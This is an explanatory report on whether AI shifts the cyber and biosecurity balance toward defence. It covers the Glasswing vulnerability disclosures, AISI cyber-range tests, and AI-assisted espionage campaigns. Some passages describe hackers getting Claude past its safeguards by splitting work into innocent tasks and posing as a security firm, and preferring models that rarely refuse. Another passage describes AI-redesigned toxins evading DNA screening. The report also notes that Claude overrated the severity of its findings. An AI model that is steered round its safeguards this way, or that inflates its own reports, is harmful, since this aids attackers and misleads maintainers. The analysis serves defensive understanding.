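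Established outside researchers seem to have moved from Glasswing firms' code to other vendors' code. Many of them earn bug bounties, which companies pay for each valid report. After the launch, a researcher who had previously worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than one who had never worked on it, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other vendors outside China. Mosk suggests that this shift benefited companies without the model. But the decline may have begun before the launch, so the model may not be the whole explanation.

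Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a similar surge without using a comparison group. The 21 large organisations it tracked disclosed about 1,550 high- and critical-severity flaws in June 2026 and 2,500 in July. The monthly record before Mythos Preview was about 490. By then the rise extended well beyond the launch partners. In Mosk's data, the database company Oracle rose from 28 disclosed flaws per month before the launch to more than 700 per month between June and September. Oracle may have joined during the June expansion, but OpenAI had also started a programme to help defenders search their code.

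An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), suggested that much of the surge may be due to money, since companies with $100 million in credits would probably have found many more flaws with an older model too. The clearest example is curl, a widely used program for transferring data, which its maintainers had already scanned with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in it, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly better than its predecessors at exploiting flaws, but was less sure that it was better at finding them on a fixed budget. The main improvements there may have been fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

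Mosk's estimate is best understood as the effect of joining Glasswing, with its credits and publicity, compared with using other available AI tools. That is the relevant figure for a company deciding whether to join, but it is probably larger than the effect of the model's skill alone.

### Did attackers get less out of it?

Publishing more flaws could have made things worse, because attackers learn where to look from disclosures and many users are slow to install the fix. Mosk therefore checked how many of the published flaws attackers later exploited.

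Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. After it, this share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms. The share that were zero-days in the strict sense fell by about 70% relative to the Chinese firms and about 60% relative to the 26 large non-Chinese ones. The drop was statistically significant over one month but not three against the Chinese firms, and over three months but not one against the non-Chinese firms. Because there were only 13 Glasswing firms, Mosk called the decline "suggestive rather than established".

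Even if the share of flaws that attackers exploit did fall, the number of attacks may not have. Before the launch, the 13 firms together disclosed about 380 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of these, or 1.7%, within three months. If the firms had disclosed twice as many flaws and attackers had still exploited 6.5, the share would have halved. This is roughly what happened, as neither the number of exploited flaws nor the number of zero-days changed significantly relative to the large non-Chinese firms. Mosk attributes the lower share to the increase in disclosed flaws.

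The zero-day share would have fallen almost automatically once code scans added thousands of flaws to the total, even if attackers were no worse off. Many zero-days come to light because somebody notices an attack, but usually nobody has used the flaws that scans find.

If defenders are finding flaws that attackers would otherwise have used, the number of zero-days should eventually fall. It may be too early to see this, because attackers had probably developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September before the programme began. The Glasswing firms also have only about four zero-days a month, so even a large fall would be hard to detect in half a year. Mosk's estimate for flaws exploited within three months is compatible with anything from a fall of about two thirds to a rise of nearly 40%.

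There is better evidence that the extra disclosures did no great harm. Relative to the large non-Chinese firms, the number of flaws with publicly available exploit code rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures, but attacks did not increase. Mosk attributes this to attackers having limited time and picking the flaws with the highest expected return. This might change if AI gave them more capacity.

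### A head start is not equal access

Attackers did not have Mythos Preview during the months that Mosk studied. His results show what happens when defenders search faster while attackers work at roughly their old speed, so neither they nor Mozilla's clean-up of Firefox are a test of defence-dominance.

Whether AI speeds up both sides or only defenders can make a large difference. In the earlier invented example of a single flaw, attackers found it before its fix was in place in about 26% of cases. That share rose to 32% when both sides searched ten times faster but fixes still took five weeks, and fell to about 4% when only defenders became ten times faster. Defenders find flaws ten times as fast in both cases, so we cannot tell from a surge in disclosures which to expect after an open release.

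A head start can still help defenders after it ends, because attackers who get the model later can't use flaws that defenders have already fixed. If the defenders in the example have the faster search to themselves for six months, they will have found and fixed about 70% of the existing flaws by the end, assuming that every flaw is fixed five weeks after it is found. Attackers who then get the same model will be searching for the other 30%, plus any flaws that programmers have added since.

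Mosk draws the same distinction. He writes that once attackers have comparable models, the outcome depends on the two sides' relative capabilities. His results also come from some of the world's richest software companies, which used a closed model with large credits. They show that such companies can use a strong model to make many more discoveries, but a small firm with downloaded weights and no security team might make far fewer.

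### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Large companies seem to have kept up with the additional flaws they found. Mosk looked at flaws that outside researchers had reported to companies through the Zero Day Initiative, which records when it passed on each report and when the company shipped a fix. The Glasswing firms took no longer to fix these flaws after they got the model than before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Before they got the model, they fixed only 28% of these flaws within 90 days. The teams that package Linux for users, who did not have the model, also passed on fixes as fast as before, typically within a day.

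These figures exclude unpublished flaws, and there may be a great many of them. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 additional disclosures a month across his 13 firms. The two numbers cover different groups of organisations, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that many flaws have not yet been fixed.

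The queue is easier to see in open-source software, where the people who must write the fixes are often volunteers. Anthropic has used its models to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. For many findings, it pays outside security firms to reproduce the problem and judge its severity before anyone reports it to the project's maintainers. Other findings go to the maintainers without this check. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals on a dashboard, and Coopersmith (2026) recorded the May totals in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

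| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of these, known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, but the backlog tripled. On average, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month and maintainers patched about 100. As of November, the outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of nearly 38,000 candidate findings. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic in May to slow down its reports because they needed more time to write patches.

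In May, Anthropic offered some innocent explanations. Maintainers normally have 90 days to fix a flaw before its details become public, and many reports were recent. Projects also sometimes patch a flaw without announcing it, so the count of fixes was probably too low. Both points still applied in November. By then, 3,225 of the reports had gone out without an independent check, and these may include false alarms. But Anthropic had also conceded that its reports were adding to the load on an already overstretched system, and the figures for the following five months support this.

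Checking the findings is a large part of the work. The outside firms judged 94% of those they reviewed to be real. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), that figure includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainers do not intend to fix, so it overstates how many reports are useful. Anthropic also says there that three of the totals fell between October and November, mainly because it found it had counted many flaws twice.

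The model also tends to overrate the severity of its findings. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Inflated ratings make it harder for a volunteer to decide which of forty reports to read first. They are also a reason to be cautious about totals of "high- or critical-severity" flaws that are based on the model's own ratings.

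Outsiders have had trouble checking Anthropic's account. Garrity, of VulnCheck, found 202 fixed flaws in the company's detailed ledger when its dashboard showed 421. The ledger had received only two bulk updates by then, which may explain some of the difference. He also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, welcomed the discoveries but thought there was "something fishy" about data that showed so few patches, and objected that Anthropic would not release the details. Anthropic says that publishing an unpatched flaw would endanger the software's users. That is a fair reason for delay, but until the details are published, others must largely trust Anthropic's numbers.

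### Can AI write the fixes too?

If fixing flaws is the bottleneck, the obvious remedy is to have AI fix them. The most careful public trial of this was the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. In the final, held in August 2025, systems built by seven teams had to find and repair flaws without human help. The organisers planted flaws in copies of real open-source programs. Together, the systems found 54 of these and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied patches for 11.

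Repairing 43 out of 54, or about 80%, is far better than the 12% on Anthropic's dashboard, but the competition left out the slowest step, which is review by a maintainer. A patch counted if it removed the flaw and the program still passed its tests. A maintainer also has to decide whether the patch suits the program's design, whether it might break something the tests do not cover, and whether to trust the stranger who sent it.

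Newer figures suggest that repair is much faster when a company fixes its own code. Anthropic sells a tool called Claude Security, which scans a customer's software and proposes fixes. Anthropic reported that in the tool's first three weeks, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. This is over three times as many as open-source maintainers were known to have patched by November, although the model was weaker than Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributes the difference to companies being able to change their own code at once, while open-source fixes usually go through volunteers and a formal disclosure process.

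The comparison is rough because Anthropic did not say how serious the 2,100 flaws were, how much of each patch the model wrote, or whether anyone checked the patches independently. But if Anthropic's explanation is right, a better model will not by itself clear the open-source backlog. Someone has to read the reports and take responsibility for the changes, which is presumably why Anthropic is also funding help for maintainers.

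### The rest of a defender's work

Finding, verifying and fixing flaws is about half of cyber defenders' work. They also have to get the fixes installed, detect intruders and respond to them, and there is much less evidence that AI has helped with any of these.

Mosk could see when a company released a fix but not when its customers installed it. Anthropic's dashboard has the same limit, and carries a warning that a flaw may remain open on many machines after a patch is released. Glasswing's results provide no evidence that users now install updates faster.

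Many intrusions exploit weaknesses that are already known. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, observe that AI-assisted attacks have so far used familiar ones, such as unpatched systems, default passwords and services left exposed to the internet. Better code from Microsoft or Google would not have removed most of these weaknesses. They think the immediate problem may be that AI finds flaws faster than organisations can fix them.

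The evidence on detection is little more than single cases. A bank in the Glasswing programme used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, after a criminal had broken into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. Researchers have measured detection far less often than attack. Only one of the fifteen or so cyber benchmarks that Epoch AI collected in June 2026 was explicitly about defence. Microsoft designed that benchmark to test whether a model can read reports about a threat and write rules that detect it in a computer system's logs.

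Hugging Face provided a comparable example for response when it used an open-weight model to analyse the actions of an intruder in July. This suggests that AI can shorten an investigation, but nobody has yet studied detection or response the way Mosk studied disclosure, by comparing organisations that had a strong model with similar ones that did not.

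## What have cyber attackers gained?

AI has made hackers faster and let small teams attack many organisations at once, mostly with techniques that defenders already knew. In tests, the newest models can also break into a well-protected simulated network without human guidance. Nobody has yet shown that they could do the same to an organisation whose security staff were watching for attacks.

### Tests on simulated networks

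The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, involves a 32-step attack on a small company with weak protection and no active defenders. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

By December, two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, a much harder range that simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI did not plant a route for the attacker to find, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on cyber security, helped review the design. The models started with a connection to the network but no passwords, and had to gain administrator control of the research division's computers. They had no human help or internet access.

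The times and costs in the table come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), and the success counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
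| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

There were few runs, and a model that succeeded only four times in five would still complete all 12 about 7% of the time. But the gap between the older model and the newer ones is too wide to be luck, and the latest model took little more than a third as long as its predecessor.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. The network had automatic protection on its machines but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections because it did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the set-up also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into. AISI therefore describes the models as starting from "assumed compromise", as if they had already got past the outer defences.

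In other ways the test may have been harder. Zero Energy had no employees to trick and no neglected old machines, both of which often help real attackers. Peter Haigh of the NCSC thinks it may be more secure than many real company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. But he warned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. The lack of such a team seems to be the biggest gap in the test, since 15 hours of experiments on a network would give a watchful defender a lot to notice.

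AISI also disabled the models' safeguards. A criminal using GPT-6 Astra through OpenAI's service would have to get round these, but someone with downloaded weights could often remove them. These tests are therefore a better guide to what criminals could do with an open-weight model of the same ability than to what they can do with OpenAI's models today.

### Real attacks

In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign by a group it called GTG-1002, which it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers used Claude to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. They got Claude to help by splitting the work into innocent-looking tasks and pretending to be a security firm testing its clients' defences.

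Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. Claude's output sometimes included passwords that did not work, or public information presented as a secret discovery, so the hackers had to check it. Anthropic closed the accounts once it had found them, which it could do because Claude is a closed model. All these details come from Anthropic itself.

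A larger campaign followed in October 2026. The American security company CrowdStrike attributed it to a Chinese espionage group that it calls Vapor Panda. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reports that the group used a model from DeepSeek and a second commercial model, both through a program called ARTEX. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* describes ARTEX as software that gives a model hacking tools, a shared record of what it has found, and a planner that divides the work among several agents.

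In 11 days the group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, telecoms providers and American defence and semiconductor companies. The agents decided which commands to run and tried another route when one failed. People chose the targets and stepped in to direct the work. Kapko (2026) reports in *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* that CrowdStrike had previously seen human hackers type up to 40 commands an hour, but with ARTEX the rate could exceed 1,500 an hour.

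It is less clear how far the attacks succeeded. CrowdStrike told Kapko that about 70% of the targets, or roughly 140 organisations, were confirmed victims or showed signs that gave it "moderate confidence" of an intrusion. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike confirmed the hackers had gone on to work inside the network at nine organisations, for example by installing a backdoor (a hidden way to get back in). These nine are firmer evidence of serious intrusions, because the 140 include less certain cases and a hacker who gets into a network may not find anything worth stealing.

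The techniques were mostly old. One Greek government body was vulnerable because it had probably not changed some authentication keys since 2022, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). The hackers gave the agent a stolen copy of these keys, which it used to read officials' email. A skilled person could have done the same, but would have had less time for the other 200 targets.

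Microsoft found that another Chinese group, Storm-0940, used ARTEX and in several cases gained privileged access to a target's cloud systems less than three hours after choosing it. CrowdStrike thought that an individual in China was probably behind a third ARTEX campaign, against South Korean financial institutions. This case is the best sign that AI is extending what people can do without state backing, though the individual may already have been very skilled.

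These cases do not show that hackers needed published weights. GTG-1002 used a closed model, and ARTEX can connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI as well as DeepSeek's. But hackers seem to care about safeguards. According to The Straits Times' *China’s hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say*, researchers at the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 say that Chinese hackers like DeepSeek because it is cheap, fairly powerful and unlikely to refuse. They say Western models are "highly sought-after", but that getting round their guardrails takes much more effort.

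### The race between attack and patch

Attackers who learn of a flaw from its disclosure often exploit it quickly. In 88% of the cases CrowdStrike measured from January to June 2026, attackers first used a proof of concept (code that demonstrates how to exploit a flaw) less than 48 hours after it was published, according to SiliconANGLE.

In December 2025, the developers of React, which many websites use, disclosed a serious flaw and released patches on the same day. Working exploit code appeared a day later, and two Chinese groups were attacking within 24 hours. Users therefore had at most two days to install the patches before these attacks began.

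Many organisations are much slower than this. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites government figures from 2025 showing that only 32% of British businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks of release. The share that actually does so may differ, because some businesses with the policy will miss the deadline and some without it will have computers that update automatically. But even a business that always updated within two weeks would be exposed for 12 days if it took the full two weeks and attacks began on the second day.

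Comparing the two figures directly makes the danger look greater than it is, because CrowdStrike's 88% covers only flaws that attackers used. Attackers leave most flaws unused, as Mosk's figures for the Glasswing firms showed. A business that takes two weeks to install all its updates will therefore fix most flaws in time but be too late for a few that matter. It often can't tell in advance which ones, and it has more updates to sort through now that AI has helped large vendors disclose more flaws.

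We also can't tell from CrowdStrike's figure how much of the attackers' speed is due to AI. It measures time from when someone publishes working code, and much of the difficult work is already done by then. Murphy and Stone expected AI to speed up the earlier step of turning the description of a flaw into a working attack. They also expected it to help attackers find related flaws in the same program, so that a single patch would protect users less. If they are right, attackers will depend less on published code, and CrowdStrike's measure will miss some of the change.

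The NCSC now advises organisations to identify and fix vulnerabilities within hours, and to take offline any old systems they cannot scan, patch or monitor. Haigh acknowledged that only the urgency of his advice was new. A hospital whose medical scanner runs on an old version of Windows may have to turn patients away if it takes the scanner offline.

### Organisations that cannot keep up

Slow patching caused great damage long before hackers had useful AI. In 2017 the WannaCry attack spread through hundreds of thousands of Windows computers two months after Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it used. The same year, hackers used a different software flaw to steal records on about 148 million Americans from Equifax, a credit agency. Equifax had known about the flaw for two months and had patched most of its systems within days, but it missed one old web application. Auditors had told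 the company years earlier to keep a proper inventory of its systems, and it had not done so.

Murphy and Stone use these cases to describe what they call trailing-edge organisations, which rely on old software, have too few security staff and struggle to install patches promptly. The category includes large firms such as Equifax, which had a security department and regular audits. By contrast, leading-edge organisations such as Google can turn new research into better protection quickly enough for it to be useful. Most theory about the offence-defence balance assumes defenders of this second kind, who respond when attackers spend more.

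So far, many trailing-edge organisations have escaped because they were not worth attacking. The reasoning can be written as an inequality. If p is the chance that an attack succeeds, V what the attacker would gain from success and c the cost of the attempt, an attack is worth making when

p × V > c

Suppose a small firm would pay a ransom of $20,000 and an attack has a 5% chance of succeeding (these numbers are invented). The attacker can expect to make $1,000, so the attack isn't worthwhile if it takes $5,000 worth of a skilled hacker's time. If AI reduces that cost to $200, the attack becomes worthwhile, even though the firm's defences are no worse than before.

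Murphy and Stone give three reasons to expect c, the cost of an attack, to fall. AI can do work that used to need a person throughout, guide people who lack the training, and remove habits and traces that help police identify the culprit. The third matters because c includes the risk of prison. Their argument can hold even if AI is no better at attack than at defence in general, because it only requires c to fall faster than neglected organisations improve, and these organisations often improve only after someone has attacked them.

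Better software from large vendors will help some of these organisations. Anyone with an iPhone or a service on Google's cloud benefits from what Apple and Google spend on security. But a business may also run programs it wrote itself, and it has to manage its own passwords and settings.

Attackers can also reach well-run companies through weaker suppliers. In March 2026 a North Korean group stole a maintainer's login details and put malicious software into Axios, a widely used open-source package, according to CrowdStrike (2026). Another group compromised more than 300 software components in one day. These attacks did not rely on existing flaws that an AI scan could have found, because the attackers added the malicious code themselves.

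The attacks of 2026 only partly fit Murphy and Stone's prediction. Most of Vapor Panda's known targets were ministries, defence companies and other traditional targets of spies. A smaller campaign that the security company Kaspersky described in November fits better, because it targeted educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. The hackers broke in by hand, then installed an AI agent that gained control of the administrators' accounts in three to four days.

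### What still holds attackers back

Money is one constraint. TeamT5 had seen no attacks with Moonshot's Kimi K3, which is more powerful than the DeepSeek models, and thought it was too expensive for hackers to run. In one of Vapor Panda's intrusions, the planning agents alone processed about 1.4 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, this would cost $1,400. That is trivial for a state that wants a foreign ministry's email, but too much for the criminal in the example above, who expected to make $1,000. The $168 in AISI's test suggests that some attacks could be much cheaper, although that figure excludes the cost of getting into the network and avoiding capture.

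Criminals must also turn an intrusion into money, and a model that breaks into networks does not do that for them. WannaCry caused losses of more than $4 billion, but victims paid only about $250,000 in ransom. If this is typical of indiscriminate attacks, cheap AI may not make them very profitable. But an attack can do enormous damage without being profitable, so a lack of profit is little protection against someone who attacks for other reasons.

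Skill still matters too. In each campaign whose details are known, people chose the targets and guided the agents, and in some they supplied stolen material or made the first break-in themselves. A researcher at Google's threat intelligence group told iTnews that there was no evidence yet of hacking without any human involvement. The results on Zero Energy suggest that some models can now work alone. Attackers may still steer them because this gets better results, or because they don't have access to models as strong as those AISI tested.

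Working at machine speed could also make intruders easier to detect. Google's researchers saw one ARTEX sequence that produced 27 events in 23 seconds, which no person at a keyboard would do. Such bursts could trigger an automatic alarm, at least until attackers slowed their agents down. But an organisation whose security staff work only in office hours may see the alarm too late.

### Has total harm risen?

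Several security firms report steep increases in attacks with AI.

| Source of the figure | What it counts | Change |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Attacks by hackers who use AI | Up 89% in 2025 |
| CrowdStrike | Attacks with AI agents | About 45 in September 2026, 126 in October by the 30th |
| TeamT5 | All attacks by Chinese state-linked groups that adopted AI | More than doubled |

NTD's *China Steals AI Capabilities It Can’t Build, Cybersecurity Firm Says* reports the first of these figures, along with CrowdStrike's view that AI had mostly sped up existing techniques. Neither of CrowdStrike's figures shows whether there were more attacks overall. If every hacker started using AI and none attacked more often, the number of attacks with AI would still rise sharply. The jump in October may also have occurred partly because investigators learned to recognise ARTEX that month.

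TeamT5's figure is more informative because it compares the same groups before and after they adopted AI. But it does not compare them with similar groups that did not adopt AI, and political tension with Taiwan or new orders from Beijing could also have increased their activity. Both firms sell protection against hackers, which gives them a reason to emphasise the threat but also access to evidence that few others have.

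None of these figures measures losses, so they don't show whether AI has increased the total harm from cyber attacks. Mosk's results on exploited flaws don't either, because his data would not include attacks that rely on stolen keys or guessed passwords. Much of the known activity is espionage, which victims may not discover for a long time. In one case in CrowdStrike's report on 2025, a Chinese group had access to a victim's network for 22 months.

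## Can defence against biological attack keep pace?

When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, it can send the patch to millions of computers within hours. Defence against a new virus takes much longer, because someone has to design a vaccine or drug, test it on people, manufacture it and physically deliver it to patients. AI mainly speeds up the design, which was already the quickest of these steps for Covid-19. Some defences work against many diseases and could be in place before an attack, but few are widely used.

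### Why attack may have the advantage

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei named biology as the area that worried him most. He argued that a contagious agent spreads by itself once released, while defenders have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment for large numbers of people. Unless they respond extremely fast, which he thought rare, much of the damage happens before they can act. He thought new technology might shift the balance towards defence, and wanted AI to help, but until then he expected society to rely mainly on preventing attacks. He was more hopeful about cyber attacks, where he thought defence might keep up if people invested in it.

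This argument applies to agents that pass from person to person. Ricin, a poison from castor beans, harms only the people an attacker exposes to it, and anthrax hardly ever spreads between people. An attack with either could be terrible, but the number of victims would not keep doubling while defenders prepared a response.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of evidence prepared with help from more than 100 experts, also notes that one study suggests attackers have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase that advantage. Elsewhere, the report describes the balance between offensive and defensive AI capabilities in general as uncertain.

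They cite *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology*, a 2025 paper by Aveggio, Patel, Nevo and Webster for the research organisation RAND. According to a summary of it, *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, the paper describes five asymmetries, of which four favour the attacker and one barely favours the defender. As with Lohn's list of reasons for cyber conflict, we can't tell how much each one matters by counting them. The paper is also more about biology than AI, so it supports the claim that attack is ahead today better than the claim that AI will make things worse.

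One of the four asymmetries is cost. Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while making billions of vaccine doses costs billions. But a pandemic can cost the world trillions, and defenders can afford to far outspend attackers when they have far more to lose, as Tabarrok argued about the navy and its aircraft carrier. The low cost of attack is worrying mainly because more people could afford to try.

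Speed is another of the four. The best evidence on speed comes from Covid-19, since nobody had ever developed a vaccine for a new disease so quickly.

### How long a vaccine takes

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the coronavirus that causes Covid-19 on 11 January 2020. The first three rows of the table follow the vaccine made by the American company Moderna, and the last covers all Covid-19 vaccines.

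| Step | Dates | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 11 to 13 January 2020 | 2 days |
| First batches and laboratory tests | 13 January to 16 March 2020 | 9 weeks |
| Trials in people, up to American authorisation | 16 March to 18 December 2020 | 9 months |
| Delivery, until half of the world's people had received a first dose | December 2020 to about November 2021 | 11 months |

Even this schedule depended on running some steps in parallel. Under Operation Warp Speed, the American government paid companies to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, which allowed delivery to start earlier than it otherwise would have.

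Amodei said in Anthropic's post of July 2026 that even this best case took years. That is fair for the world as a whole, but a little pessimistic about rich countries. Half of American adults were fully vaccinated by late May 2021, between 16 and 17 months after the sequence was published. In low-income countries, fewer than one person in ten had received a first dose by the end of that year.

The two-day design time is also misleading, because researchers had spent years studying related coronaviruses and already knew which part of the virus to target. Scientists have known about HIV for four decades and still have no vaccine. If an attacker used an agent unlike any that vaccine makers had studied, design could become the slowest step.

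### Which steps AI could shorten

Most of the evidence that AI can help concerns design and laboratory work. Bengio and colleagues describe AlphaProteo, a Google DeepMind system that designs new proteins, and AI agents that automate the cycle of designing and testing proteins. Many of the designs fail in the laboratory, but testing a batch of them is much faster than producing designs by hand. Other agents review the literature, suggest hypotheses and plan experiments, and some have rediscovered findings that researchers had not yet published.

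These results make it plausible that AI will speed up the early search for vaccines and drugs, but they do not show that any patient has received one sooner. Bengio and colleagues write only that AI could accelerate this research.

Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine took 342 days from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to authorisation. If AI had made the design instant and halved the time for laboratory work, it would have saved about 34 days, or 10%. Trials and authorisation took 277 days, or 81% of the total.

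AI might shorten trials a little by helping researchers choose sites, analyse data or write documents for regulators, and it might make some trials unnecessary by predicting which candidates will fail. But a better model would not make volunteers' immune systems respond sooner. In its Covid-19 vaccine trial, Moderna gave volunteers two doses 28 days apart, then had to wait until enough of them had caught the disease to compare those who had received the vaccine with those who had not.

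### What it would take to do it in 100 days

In 2021 the G7 countries adopted the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have a vaccine ready for its first authorisation and for large-scale manufacture within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. Faster design alone would not achieve this. If design took no time but the first batches and laboratory tests still took 63 days, 37 days would remain for the trials. Giving two doses 28 days apart and then waiting two weeks for immunity to develop would alone take 42 days.

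Most of the work would therefore have to happen before the outbreak. Researchers would need to have developed prototype vaccines for each family of viruses that might cause a pandemic and completed early safety trials. Trial sites and factories would have to be ready, and regulators would have to agree in advance to accept signs of a good immune response before there was full proof of protection.

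AI may be more useful for this preparation than in the emergency itself, because there are many virus families and each needs its own prototype. But someone would have to pay for idle factories in years without a pandemic. And the 100 days end when the vaccine is ready to be authorised, before most people have received a dose.

A contagious disease can spread widely in 100 days. Suppose an attacker infects ten people, each infected person infects two others, and each round of infection takes five days (these numbers are invented). There would be 20 rounds in 100 days, and the last would produce about 10 million new infections.

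### Defences that work against many diseases

Some defences work without anyone knowing what the disease is. A respirator, a close-fitting mask such as an N95, filters out particles whichever virus they carry. Ventilation and air filters remove particles from a room. Far-UVC lamps emit a kind of ultraviolet light that inactivates germs in the air and appears to be safe for people in the room. These measures can help without stopping every infection, because even a partial reduction compounds from one round of infection to the next. The table uses the same invented outbreak.

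| Reduction in transmission | People infected by each case | New infections in the 20th round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 10 million |
| 20% | 1.6 | 120,000 |
| 40% | 1.2 | 380 |
| 60% | 0.8 | None (the outbreak dies out) |

This is much simpler than a real outbreak, in which people change their behaviour once they notice the danger. But it explains why modest measures in place on the first day can help more than an excellent vaccine a year later. Early detection helps for the same reason. If no other measures are in place, defenders who notice the outbreak five days sooner face half as many new infections when they begin to respond.

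Systems for detecting outbreaks are partly in place. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States built a network that monitors wastewater at more than a thousand sites, but it mostly tests for a set list of viruses. To detect an unknown agent, laboratories need metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample. Some hospitals and pilot projects use it, but it is far from routine. Harvard's Belfer Center considers outbreak detection too reactive for biological threats that involve AI, because health systems often identify a disease only after it has begun to spread. The center says that wider sequencing, sampling of air and wastewater, and AI tools that search the results for anomalies could shorten the delay.

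Respirators are the most mature of these defences. Factories make them in large numbers and hospitals use them every day. But hospitals ran short of them in the first months of Covid-19, and few households keep a supply. They also work only if people wear them properly, and many people will not do so until they believe they are in danger.

Cleaner indoor air needs less cooperation from the public but more work on buildings. Since 2023, America's Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has recommended enough ventilation and filtration to replace or clean the air in an occupied room at least five times an hour. The recommendation is not binding, and many older buildings do not meet it. Few buildings have far-UVC lamps, and Amodei lists them as an area for research investment.

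Even a government that does not expect AI-assisted attacks has reason to pay for this equipment, since it would reduce influenza every winter. It would do less against diseases that spread through food, water or insects. Bengio and colleagues also found little concrete evidence of how well most measures of this kind would work against threats from AI. The main obstacles seem to be money and installation, which better AI models do not remove.

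### How DNA suppliers screen orders

Defenders can also try to stop an attacker from making the agent. Many companies make DNA to order for researchers. Before shipping an order, many suppliers run software that compares the sequence with a database of known toxins and pathogens, and some also check who the customer is.

In *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, calls synthetic DNA the most promising place to intervene, because an order reveals both what someone wants and who they are. IFP counted fewer than 50 people in the world who work on the problem full-time.

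AI can exploit a weakness in the screening software. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and its shape largely determines what it does. Different chains can fold into similar shapes. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares changing a protein's chain while keeping its shape to paraphrasing a sentence. Software that looks for familiar chains may therefore miss a dangerous protein that AI has redesigned.

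### A test of the screening software

Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft began to test this weakness in October 2023, and their team published the results in *Science* in October 2025. Ticong (2025) reports in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* that they used freely available protein design models to rewrite 72 legally controlled proteins, including ricin and botulinum toxin. This gave them more than 70,000 DNA sequences, which they ran through the software that suppliers use. They did the whole test on computers and manufactured none of the sequences.

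One screening tool flagged only about 23% of the variants. Up to 100% of the ricin variants escaped detection. Most screening software developers then updated their tools, and average detection rose to 72%.

*Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, gives a higher figure of 97%, which covers only the variants that computer measures rated as more likely to keep working. About 3% of those variants still got through. This figure is more useful than the lower one because a redesigned toxin that no longer works is harmless. But it relies on those measures being right, and because it is an average over several tools, it may overstate how well the weakest ones perform.

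A follow-up laboratory study has provided some reassurance. Researchers made redesigned versions of harmless proteins and tested whether they still worked. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) interpret the results as evidence that the design tools tested may not be good enough to produce working proteins that escape the updated software.

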